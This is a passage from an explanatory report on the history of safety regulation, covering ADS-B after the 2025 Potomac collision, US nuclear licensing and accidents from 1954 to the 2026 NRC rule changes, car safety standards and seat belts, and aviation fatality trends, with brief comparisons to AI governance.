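Equipment played a smaller part. The jet's collision-warning system worked as designed, which meant that at low altitude it did not give its strongest alerts, the ones that tell pilots how to manoeuvre. With a newer technology called ADS-B, aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, obtained from satellites, and aircraft with ADS-B In receive these broadcasts. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) estimates that a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew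 59 seconds before impact.

The FAA closed the airspace to most helicopters straight after the crash, and removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts in March 2025. An interim rule made the restrictions permanent on January 23, 2026. Helicopters may now enter the area only for essential flights, such as medical emergencies, police work and transport for the President, and controllers keep aeroplanes away while they are there. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the FAA has also ended visual separation within 5 nautical miles of the airport.

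Congress has taken longer to act on the equipment. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own bill in April 2026. In November, negotiators agreed on the terms for civilian aircraft but not for the military (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). They announced a full agreement on December 7. Aircraft already required to carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The bill would also stop the armed forces from using an exemption meant for sensitive missions to avoid broadcasting their position on routine flights.

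The Black Hawk was not broadcasting that night, but closing the exemption alone would not have been enough. The NTSB found that ADS-B Out on the helicopter would not have changed what the jet's crew or the controller knew, because the jet had no ADS-B In to receive the signal and the controller already had the helicopter's position. The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In before the crash, but the FAA had not required it. As of December 7, 2026, neither chamber of Congress had voted on the final text, which congressional leaders expected to attach to a year-end package.

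## Why was nuclear power licensed before its first major accident, and what did accidents change?

The US Congress wrote safety laws for steamboats, cars and aircraft after they had killed many people. However, it required a licence for privately owned reactors in 1954, three years before the first large American nuclear power station began supplying electricity and 25 years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

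Unlike the earlier technologies, nuclear power was licensed before its first major accident because it began as a government monopoly. A year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed no private commercial use of nuclear energy. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written for the American nuclear regulator, the Act put the whole field under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act also kept most technical information about producing nuclear fuel and power secret, so it controlled research far more tightly than any law on boilers, cars or aircraft.

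The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed these controls. American officials worried less about electricity supplies than about the prestige the Soviet Union would gain if it developed civilian nuclear power first. Companies had complained that secrecy was holding them back. Congress opened the technical data to them and let them own reactors, but only under licence. Unlike most new licensing laws, the Act gave companies a freedom they had never had.

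In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes the common objection that states held most of the risky nuclear technology in the mid-1950s, while industry drives much more of AI development. This difference limits what the nuclear case can show about technologies that companies develop themselves.

Nuclear law also drew on earlier injuries, though not from power stations. Doctors and scientists had learned from burns, sterility and cancer that X-rays and radium were dangerous. An American committee recommended the first numerical limit on exposure in 1934, and the AEC's first radiation rules, which took effect in 1957, followed the limits of a later expert committee. In December 1952 an experimental reactor at Chalk River in Canada was badly damaged when some of its fuel melted, but nobody died, and the accident did not prompt Congress to act in 1954.

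### Four permissions

The 1954 Act requires a licence for civilian nuclear materials and facilities, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains. A company that wanted to run a power station needed several licences.

| Permission | What it controls | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Whether the company may start building a proposed reactor on a particular site | Development-based |
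| Operating licence | Whether the finished plant is safe enough to load fuel, and how the company runs it | Product and use-based |
| Operator's licence | Whether a person is qualified to work the controls | Use-based |
| Materials licence | Who may hold nuclear material, and how they guard and account for it | Development-based or use-based, depending on the holder's purpose |

The Act doesn't exempt research, so a university needs a licence even for a small teaching reactor. Congress did, however, tell the regulator to regulate research reactors no more than safety and security require. Engineers can design a reactor on paper without permission, but unlike a carmaker building a prototype, they need a licence to build even an experimental one.

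Some of this strictness comes from the link with weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, so a government that wants to control bombs has to control some peaceful work as well. According to Röhrlich, most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have involved disagreement about where to draw the line between peaceful and military work. The construction permit, however, was meant to protect the public from an accident at a plant that nobody intended to use for weapons, so it is better evidence about regulating technologies with peaceful purposes.

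The AEC could issue a construction permit before the design was finished, as long as it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public. It judged each application separately because engineers knew too little about matters such as how radiation weakens metal, and because it wanted companies to try different designs. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviewed each application. The company could resolve the remaining safety questions during construction, and the AEC would check the answers before allowing fuel into the reactor.

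In 1956 the AEC had to decide how much uncertainty to accept when a group of electricity companies wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Its advisory committee concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the agency was still considering the permit, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one and added the word "conditional". They also refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the committee's report.

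The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in the completed reactor, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident shows that an operating licence had not removed the risk, but it doesn't prove the committee right, because the committee had complained that information was missing.

Congress responded to the dispute over the permit in 1957, long before that accident. It wrote the advisory committee into law, ordered publication of its reports on licensing cases and required a public hearing on every reactor application. But the AEC still had the conflicting duties of promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Commissioner Willard Libby had warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could end the technology before it got started. Walker and Wellock argue that the AEC took safety seriously but found it easier to assume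 that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors.

After years of criticism, Congress split the agency in 1974. The promotional work went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975.

Under the two-step procedure, companies also risked finishing a plant and then failing to get permission to run it. That risk became clear in the 1980s at Shoreham, on Long Island. New York State refused to take part in emergency planning because it said people could not escape the island in a serious accident. The NRC gave the completed plant a licence for low-power operation, but its owner eventually agreed with the state never to run it commercially. In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, which an NRC timeline describes as a single licence to build and operate. Under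 this alternative, the regulator settles most safety questions before construction, but the company must complete much more of its design before applying.

### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Even with a licence, companies were reluctant to build because an accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that without further protection it would stop work on a power station near Chicago.

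The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover for each accident to the existing $60 million, and limited the industry's total liability to the combined $560 million. The government figure was fairly arbitrary. Senator Clinton Anderson chose it because he didn't want to give the industry a "blank check". The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

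In the worst case in an AEC study published that year, an accident killed 3,400 people and did $7 billion of property damage. The Act's limit on the industry's liability was only 8% of that property damage, and insurers and taxpayers would have paid most of that 8%. In terms of Shavell's formula, the Act capped the payment however great the harm, so liability gave a reactor owner little reason to prevent the worst accidents, and licensing was needed to prevent them.

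The Act did benefit victims, since a bankrupt company would have paid them even less. In 1966 Congress also changed the law so that victims of a serious release of radiation would not have to prove negligence. From 1975 it gradually replaced the government's money with industry contributions. If an accident now costs more than the $500 million covered by private insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This brings the total available to about $16 billion and gives each company a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

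### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks around electrical cables with a candle, whose flame would flicker in a draught. The candle set fire to the insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors affected.

Nuclear plants have backup systems so that one failure doesn't cause an accident, but at Browns Ferry cables for the main and backup systems ran close together. If each of two pumps has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when it is needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a fire will destroy the cables to both pumps, the chance of losing both rises about 100-fold, to about one in 10,000, and making each pump more reliable would hardly reduce it.

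In 1980 the NRC required plants to protect from fire at least one set of the equipment needed to shut the reactor down. An owner could separate the cables of the main and backup systems with a wall that would resist fire for three hours. If it installed fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment, it could instead use a one-hour barrier or keep the cables 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between. These were mostly design standards, in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, and they applied to plants already running.

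### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

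A light in the control room went out when the valve received the electrical signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and no instrument showed them directly whether it had. Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. But the reading on one gauge made it look as if there was too much water in the system, because steam forming around the reactor had pushed water up into the tank where the gauge took its reading. The operators had been trained not to let that tank fill, since they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle.

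More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the top of the fuel was out of the water. About half the core eventually melted.

The thick containment building around the reactor held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 inside escaped. Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But about 144,000 people left the area over five days, partly because the NRC's chairman feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor might explode. The NRC later worked out that there was too little oxygen for an explosion.

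Operator error was only part of the cause of the Three Mile Island accident. A valve failed, the control panel was misleading, and the crew followed training that did not cover the situation. In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and the crew found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos warning that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

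President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, concluded that the fundamental problems were with people and organisations rather than equipment. The commission blamed managers, trainers and the NRC as well as the crew. The industry and the NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and paid too little attention to small failures that a confused crew could make worse. The commission also warned that a large and complicated set of rules could harm safety if companies put their effort into complying instead of looking for hazards.

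The NRC wrote many new rules anyway, but a large share of them concerned the people in the control room and the information they had.

| Problem at Three Mile Island | Later change |
|---|---|
| The light showed the signal to the valve, not the valve's position | Plants installed instruments that show whether the valve is open |
| The crew misjudged how much water covered the fuel | New displays show how close the cooling water is to boiling |
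| The crew had to identify the fault before choosing a procedure | New procedures start from measurements such as temperature and pressure |
| Simulator training had not included this kind of accident | Operators train on simulators that match their own control room, and take stricter tests |
| The lesson of the 1977 incident did not reach the crew | The NRC set up an office to study incidents across all plants |
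| Local officials were not ready for an evacuation | Each plant needs an emergency plan for the area within 10 miles |

The NRC also stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant site. The resident inspector programme began in the late 1970s, before the accident, though it is sometimes described as a result of the accident. Walker and Wellock write that the NRC "expanded" the programme afterwards. Residents work at the plant every day, so they can see how a company behaves when it isn't preparing for an inspection.

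### Calculating the risk

The accident also increased interest in probabilistic risk analysis, a method of estimating how often chains of failures will lead to disaster. Engineers start with an event such as a stopped pump, list what could go wrong next, and multiply the probabilities along each path. For example, suppose a plant loses its normal water supply once a year, the relief valve then sticks open one time in 50, and the crew misreads the situation one time in ten. The expected frequency of that accident is

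1 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500 per year.

About 70 reactors were running in the United States in 1979. If each had such an accident once in 500 years, there would be one somewhere in the country about every seven years. The calculation also shows where to spend money. Training that made the crew's mistake ten times rarer would reduce the risk as much as making the valve stick a tenth as often.

The AEC had commissioned the first large study of this kind in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. His final report, published in October 1975, concluded that nuclear power was much less risky than fires, dam failures and other familiar hazards. Critics said it had missed many of the ways an accident could happen and that its summary claimed more than its data supported. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later.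 It was roughly the kind of accident the study had warned about, since the study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than large broken pipes.

So the method was more useful for finding weak points than for proving that reactors were safe overall. In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to look for weaknesses using this method or a similar one. It still can't account for a path to an accident that nobody has thought of, or for a shared cause of several failures that analysts overlook, like the fire at Browns Ferry.

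### How the industry inspects itself

Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. An accident at one plant could turn the public against every company. By 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power, according to Just Security.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies and spends a couple of weeks watching crews work, interviewing people and checking maintenance. It looks for excellent practice rather than compliance with the NRC's minimum standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The grades aren't public, but chief executives have heard at INPO's meetings how their plants compare with others.

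The grades can also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. It covers damage to the plant and the cost of replacing lost electricity, while the Price-Anderson system covers harm to the public. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. If claims exhaust its funds, NEIL can demand extra payments from its members, so each member has a financial reason to care how well the others are run.

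Insurance can make a company less careful, since somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more harm than this carelessness causes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the insured company's customers. NEIL fits part of that description, because it has few customers, knows their business well and could lose a great deal from one accident. But it covers its customers' own losses, not their neighbours', so it can improve public safety only when the same precautions protect both.

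The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of self-regulation. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the plant's owner a damning report, and the owner's two top executives left early in 1988. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that its influence depended partly on the NRC's backing. Peach Bottom supports his conclusion, since the executives left only after the NRC had acted.

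### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test on April 26, 1986. The operators wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. They turned off safety systems, let the reactor fall to very low power and withdrew too many of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction.

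The design made these mistakes catastrophic. In this type of reactor, boiling in the cooling water could speed up the reaction. The control rods had graphite tips that briefly increased the reaction as the rods began to enter the core, so pressing the emergency shutdown button probably helped set off the final surge. The reactor had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites an estimate of 4,000 eventual cancer deaths.

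International experts first blamed the Chernobyl disaster mostly on the operators. In 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design, whose dangers the operators had not fully known. A use-based rule against running at low power would have prevented the disaster if the crew had obeyed it, and a product rule about the control rods might have prevented it even if they hadn't.

An earthquake and tsunami, rather than the crew, started the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On March 11, 2011, the earthquake cut off outside power, and the emergency generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had designed its defences for a wave of under 6 metres. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. As at Browns Ferry, one event had disabled both the main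 system and its backups.

The plant's design did not account for the hazard, although the company's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for more study instead of building better defences. Licensing tests a plant against the hazards that the company and regulator have agreed to consider, so the licence has to change when the evidence about those hazards changes.

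In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies their designers had not planned for, and told them to recalculate their flood and earthquake risks. When the NRC turned the orders into permanent rules in 2019, its commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. The majority preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

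### Loosening the rules since 2024

For most of this history, accidents and public distrust led to stricter rules. In 2024 Congress moved toward lighter regulation with the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The act required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the use or benefits of nuclear power. It also cut fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors and set faster timetables for some applications.

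President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025, went much further. It required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the order also made it government policy to quadruple the country's fleet of commercial reactors by 2050.

The NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies can now support an application with test data and approvals from reactor projects run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Under the rule, they must still show that they meet the NRC's standards and explain any differences in design, site or hazards. Supporters can reasonably say that reviewing the same evidence twice adds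 delay without adding safety. But the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, so the more the NRC relies on the department's judgement, the more it weakens the 1974 separation between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

A second rule, issued in November, reduces the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the rule will focus the committee's expertise on new designs and important safety questions. The committee's chairman also supports it. Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026) reports that the change would end compulsory committee review of 85 licence renewals. The NRC used a "direct final rule", a procedure for changes that an agency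 expects to be uncontroversial. It can still withdraw the rule if it receives serious objections before comments close on December 17.

The NRC has proposed much larger changes than these two. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from the summer of 2026. Another proposal, in September, would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, allow more flexible control room staffing and change the earthquake rules. The NRC also wants less drug and alcohol testing of plant workers, although 1,174 workers failed tests in 2025, the most in five years (Moltzen, 2026, *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*).

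The proposal on radiation has been especially controversial. Workers may receive up to 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, but plants must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC wants to drop that second requirement and rely on defined thresholds. Regulators have long used a model in which risk rises in proportion to dose, with each rem adding about 0.05 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. Twenty years at the limit would therefore add 5 percentage points, while 20 years at a tenth of a rem a year, closer to what plant workers typically receive, would add 0.1. If the model is right, much of the protection comes from keeping doses far below the limit. Critics of the model reply that nobody has clearly measured harm at very low doses, so plants may be spending money to avoid a risk that doesn't exist.

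The NRC has tried to relax radiation rules before. In 1990 it proposed to exempt some materials that would expose people to no more than a thousandth of a rem a year. Members of the public called for the commissioners to resign, and the agency shelved the plan.

According to a letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the current revision covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The letter supports more efficient regulation but asks whether the NRC has studied the combined effect of so many changes. This is a serious objection. Nuclear safety depends on several layers of protection, and a cut that is harmless while the other layers are intact may not be if they are being weakened too. For example, many reports of minor events are probably a waste of time, but the minor incident at Davis-Besse in 1977 involved the same kind of valve failure as the 1979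 accident at Three Mile Island.

There is a good case for changing some of the NRC's rules, many of which it wrote for large water-cooled reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* criticises the NRC for permitting four small reactors without conventional containment buildings beside a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. These reactors are helium-cooled, and their designer relies on ceramic coatings around tiny grains of fuel to hold in the radioactive material. Requiring the same building for every design could add cost for little benefit. However, the containment building at Three Mile Island worked in a real accident, and the new design has much less operating experience.

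Comparing such designs carefully requires enough qualified reviewers. The NRC expects a large increase in applications for advanced reactors, and Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in its September 2026 report *Nuclear Power* that the NRC needs to improve how it determines its future staffing needs.

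## Did these rules save lives, and what did they cost?

American roads have become far safer since Congress passed the car safety laws of 1966, but so much else changed that the fall in deaths doesn't show how much the laws achieved. States built the interstate highways. Ambulances arrived sooner and surgeons saved more of the injured. Baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years, and women, who have fewer fatal crashes, did more of the driving. As incomes rose, people might also have bought safer cars without any law. The effect of the rules for aircraft and reactors is also hard to isolate, because designs and crews improved over the same period.

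Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for NHTSA, tried to separate vehicle technology from everything else. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, to 19% of the earlier rate. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology, including the greater use of seat belts, cut the risk to 44% of its earlier level and that all other causes together cut it to 43%:

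0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19.

The two contributions are almost the same size, but they came at different times. Most of the improvement from other causes came between 1965 and 1975, just as the first federal standards took effect. Vehicle technology had reduced the risk by less than 10% by 1975, partly because many cars on the road were older than the standards. Simply comparing the death rates of 1965 and 1975 would therefore credit the new law with a large fall that it mostly didn't cause. From 1983 to 2012, vehicle technology accounted for most of the fall.

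### NHTSA's estimate for 1968 to 2019

In December 2024 NHTSA published its fullest accounts yet of the costs and benefits of its vehicle safety standards. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths, 49 million injuries and damage to 65 million vehicles between 1968 and 2019. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, put the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at $1.05 trillion, in 2019 dollars.

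The estimates are based on NHTSA's studies of how well each technology works in real crashes. Kahane's 2015 report shows how to convert these results into lives saved, by starting with the people who died and working out how many more would have died without each technology in turn. Suppose 381 drivers wearing belts die in frontal crashes, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Air bags cut deaths in such crashes by 25.3%, so 510 drivers would have died without them. Belts cut deaths by 42%, so 879 would have died without belts either. If the steering columns had also been rigid, 1,000 would have died. The three technologies together therefore saved 619 drivers.

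Comparing death rates with and without belts could overstate their benefit, since people who wear belts may also drive more carefully. To avoid this, NHTSA studied cars with two people in front, who were in the same crash. When neither wore a belt, 0.983 drivers died for every passenger who died. When only the driver wore one, the ratio was 0.489, which implies that the belt halved the driver's risk. Once states began fining people for not wearing belts, survivors had a reason to tell the police they had been wearing one. The apparent benefit rose to over 60%, and NHTSA had to correct for the false reports.

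Engineers took safety equipment apart to find out what it cost to make. In the average new car in 2019, the safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965 cost $2,428 and weighed 239 pounds. The cost includes the extra fuel needed to carry that weight.

Most of the $17.3 trillion is the value of longer and healthier lives, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid danger. The remaining $3.7 trillion is savings on things like medical care, lost work and damaged property, and that alone is about 3.5 times the cost.

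In its announcement, NHTSA attributes the full totals to the standards, but the totals also cover equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. Simons and colleagues separate the voluntary equipment from what the standards required.

| Billions of 2019 dollars | Voluntary | Due to the standards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 464 | 586 | 1,050 |
| Benefits, including quality of life | 6,423 | 10,888 | 17,311 |
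| Benefits, economic savings only | 1,444 | 2,268 | 3,712 |

The researchers treat a feature as voluntarily adopted only in the share of new cars that had it just before NHTSA formally proposed the rule. If 30% of cars had it then and all cars had it later, they credit the standard with the other 70%. This assumes the feature would have stopped spreading if NHTSA had done nothing, which is often wrong, as it was for electronic stability control. They also make a smaller error in the other direction by counting all early equipment as if it met the final standard, when some of it may not have.

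Dividing the total cost by the deaths prevented gives about $1.2 million per death, well below the more than $10 million at which the US transport department valued preventing a death in 2019. But this figure assigns the whole cost to preventing deaths and none to preventing the 49 million injuries. It also leaves out the cost of running NHTSA, police time, most seat belt campaigns and the discomfort of wearing belts. The figure is also an average across measures with very different effects. Antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), while seat belts account for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives that Kahane estimates vehicle technology saved between 1960 and 2012.

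Estimates that cover more measures can be far larger. Jensen (2018), in *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*, reports an estimate of 5.8 million deaths prevented between 1968 and 2015, but this includes deaths prevented by other measures, such as enforcing drink-driving laws.

### How much would have happened anyway?

Mashaw and Harfst are more sceptical. They use NHTSA's earlier figures to argue that nearly three quarters of the fall in the death rate between 1960 and 2002 would have happened without the safety technologies. The rate fell from about 4.6 deaths per 100 million miles to 1.25, and NHTSA estimated that it would have fallen to 2.18 without the technologies.

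The technologies' share of the fall, about 28%, is calculated correctly but depends on counting the other causes first. Those causes cut the rate by 53%, and the technologies then cut what was left by 43%. If the 43% cut is applied to the 1960 rate first, the technologies' share rises to 59%. Neither order is the right one, so it is fairer to say that both contributions were large.

Their objection to NHTSA's baseline is stronger. The agency compares actual deaths with an estimate of how many would have occurred if cars had kept their 1960 technology for decades and nobody had worn a belt. Mashaw and Harfst find this scenario hardly plausible, since carmakers had been introducing safety technologies before any standard required them. They also point out that by 2002 NHTSA could link only ten of its 43 active standards to lives saved. The standard covering belts and air bags accounted for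 73% of the lives saved that year by technologies tied to standards.

If a standard just brought a feature forward by a few years, only the lives saved in those years can be credited to the law, as with the Steamboat Act of 1852. But the law also added the feature's cost for only those years. Counting this way therefore greatly reduces the number of lives attributed to the standards, but does much less to show that they weren't worth the money.

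### Do safer cars make people drive more dangerously?

The economist Sam Peltzman went further in 1975, concluding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Engineering studies at the time implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment, but Peltzman argued that changes in behaviour had cancelled out the whole gain. He reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to slow down, so they drive faster and crash more often. Economists now call this offsetting behaviour the Peltzman effect. His data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

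The mechanism is plausible, but it has to be very strong to cancel out a good safety device. If a seat belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 45%, its wearer would have to be in about 1.8 times as many equally severe crashes (1 ÷ 0.55) to face the same danger as before.

Most later studies contradicted Peltzman's findings. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Robertson noted that Peltzman had used trends in published death statistics, which make it hard to separate the effect of the rules from other influences. Robertson's *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile, and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. If their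 drivers had become reckless, those collisions should have increased.

Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but the benefit of the equipment appeared to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found no significant support for the theory, but they did find that seat belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA's estimate implied.

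Some drivers probably do take more risks in safer cars, as Peltzman argued, but not enough to cancel out the whole safety benefit. A regulator who ignores this response will tend to overestimate how much a new safety device will help.

### Seat belts

Belts are the best case for studying how product rules and use-based rules combine, because researchers have counted how many people wore them under each. A belt has to be in the car and someone has to put it on, so the share of deaths it prevents is roughly

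share of cars with belts × share of people wearing them × effectiveness.

If every car has seat belts and wearing one cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%, belts prevent about 5% of front-seat deaths when 11% of occupants wear them and about 39% when 86% do.

The federal standard required belts in new cars from January 1968. Few people wore them. NHTSA tried a buzzer and a flashing light from 1972, but drivers could get around them by tying a knot in the belt. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in which 25% of drivers wore belts in 1972 cars with the buzzer, compared with 23% in those without it.

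The ignition interlock on 1974 models worked much better at first. In a survey of several cities, 59% of drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. But many owners disconnected it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* (Robertson, 1976) found that only very modest gains in belt use remained in the 1974–76 models. The four-to-eight-second chime that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers wore belts with the chime and 12.8% without any reminder.

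Belt use rose when states made wearing a belt compulsory, starting with New York in December 1984. A product rule helped bring about these laws. That year Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the requirement if states covering two thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. The carmakers paid for a huge lobbying campaign for such laws. Most states passed a belt law, but the offer's conditions were not met, so Americans got air bags as well.

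| Year | State of the law | Front-seat wearing rate | Lives saved that year by all vehicle technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Belts required in new cars; interlock rule banned | 19% | 3,240 |
| 1982 | No state wearing laws | 11% | 4,057 |
| 1984 | New York's law takes effect in December | 14% | 4,835 |
| 1987 | Laws in 29 states | 42% | 9,992 |
| 1994 | Laws in nearly every state | 58% | 15,263 |
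| 2012 | Police in 33 states can stop a car over belts alone | 86% | 27,621 |

These figures come from Kahane. The wearing rates before 1994 cover only drivers in 19 cities, so they aren't strictly comparable with later rates. The last column includes air bags and everything else, but belts alone saved 15,485 lives in 2012. The number of lives saved each year roughly doubled in the three years after 1984, although the cars had changed little.

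Enforcement also mattered. Under a "primary" law, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while under a "secondary" law they need another reason to stop the car. In 2002, according to the Transportation Research Board, 80% of people wore belts in states with primary laws and 69% elsewhere. The gap has since narrowed: NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives rates of 91.9% and 88.7%, and a national rate of 91.3%.

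Laws requiring people to wear seat belts save fewer lives than the simple formula predicts. The formula implies that the rise in belt use from 14% to 42% should have cut front-seat deaths by about 13%. According to the entry on Cohen and Einav's paper in FORRT's catalogue of replication studies, Anderson and colleagues (2023) linked primary laws to a fall of 5 to 9% in occupant deaths. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but one reason for a gap is that careful drivers obey first. In 2024 about 91% of people in front seats wore belts, yet 40% of those killed there in the daytime were not wearing one. If belted and unbelted people had equally frequent and equally bad crashes, the unbelted would make up only about 15% of the deaths, even after allowing for the protection belts give. People who refuse belts must be in more crashes, or worse ones, so a law that got them to wear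 belts would save more lives per new wearer than the earlier laws did.

### Aviation

Flying has become safer even faster than driving has. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated how many times passengers worldwide boarded an airliner for each passenger death.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
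| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. In 2025, the collision near Washington and the crash of an Air India airliner in June together killed more than 300 people. Crashes are now rare enough that one or two can completely change a year's figures, so averages over several years are a better guide.

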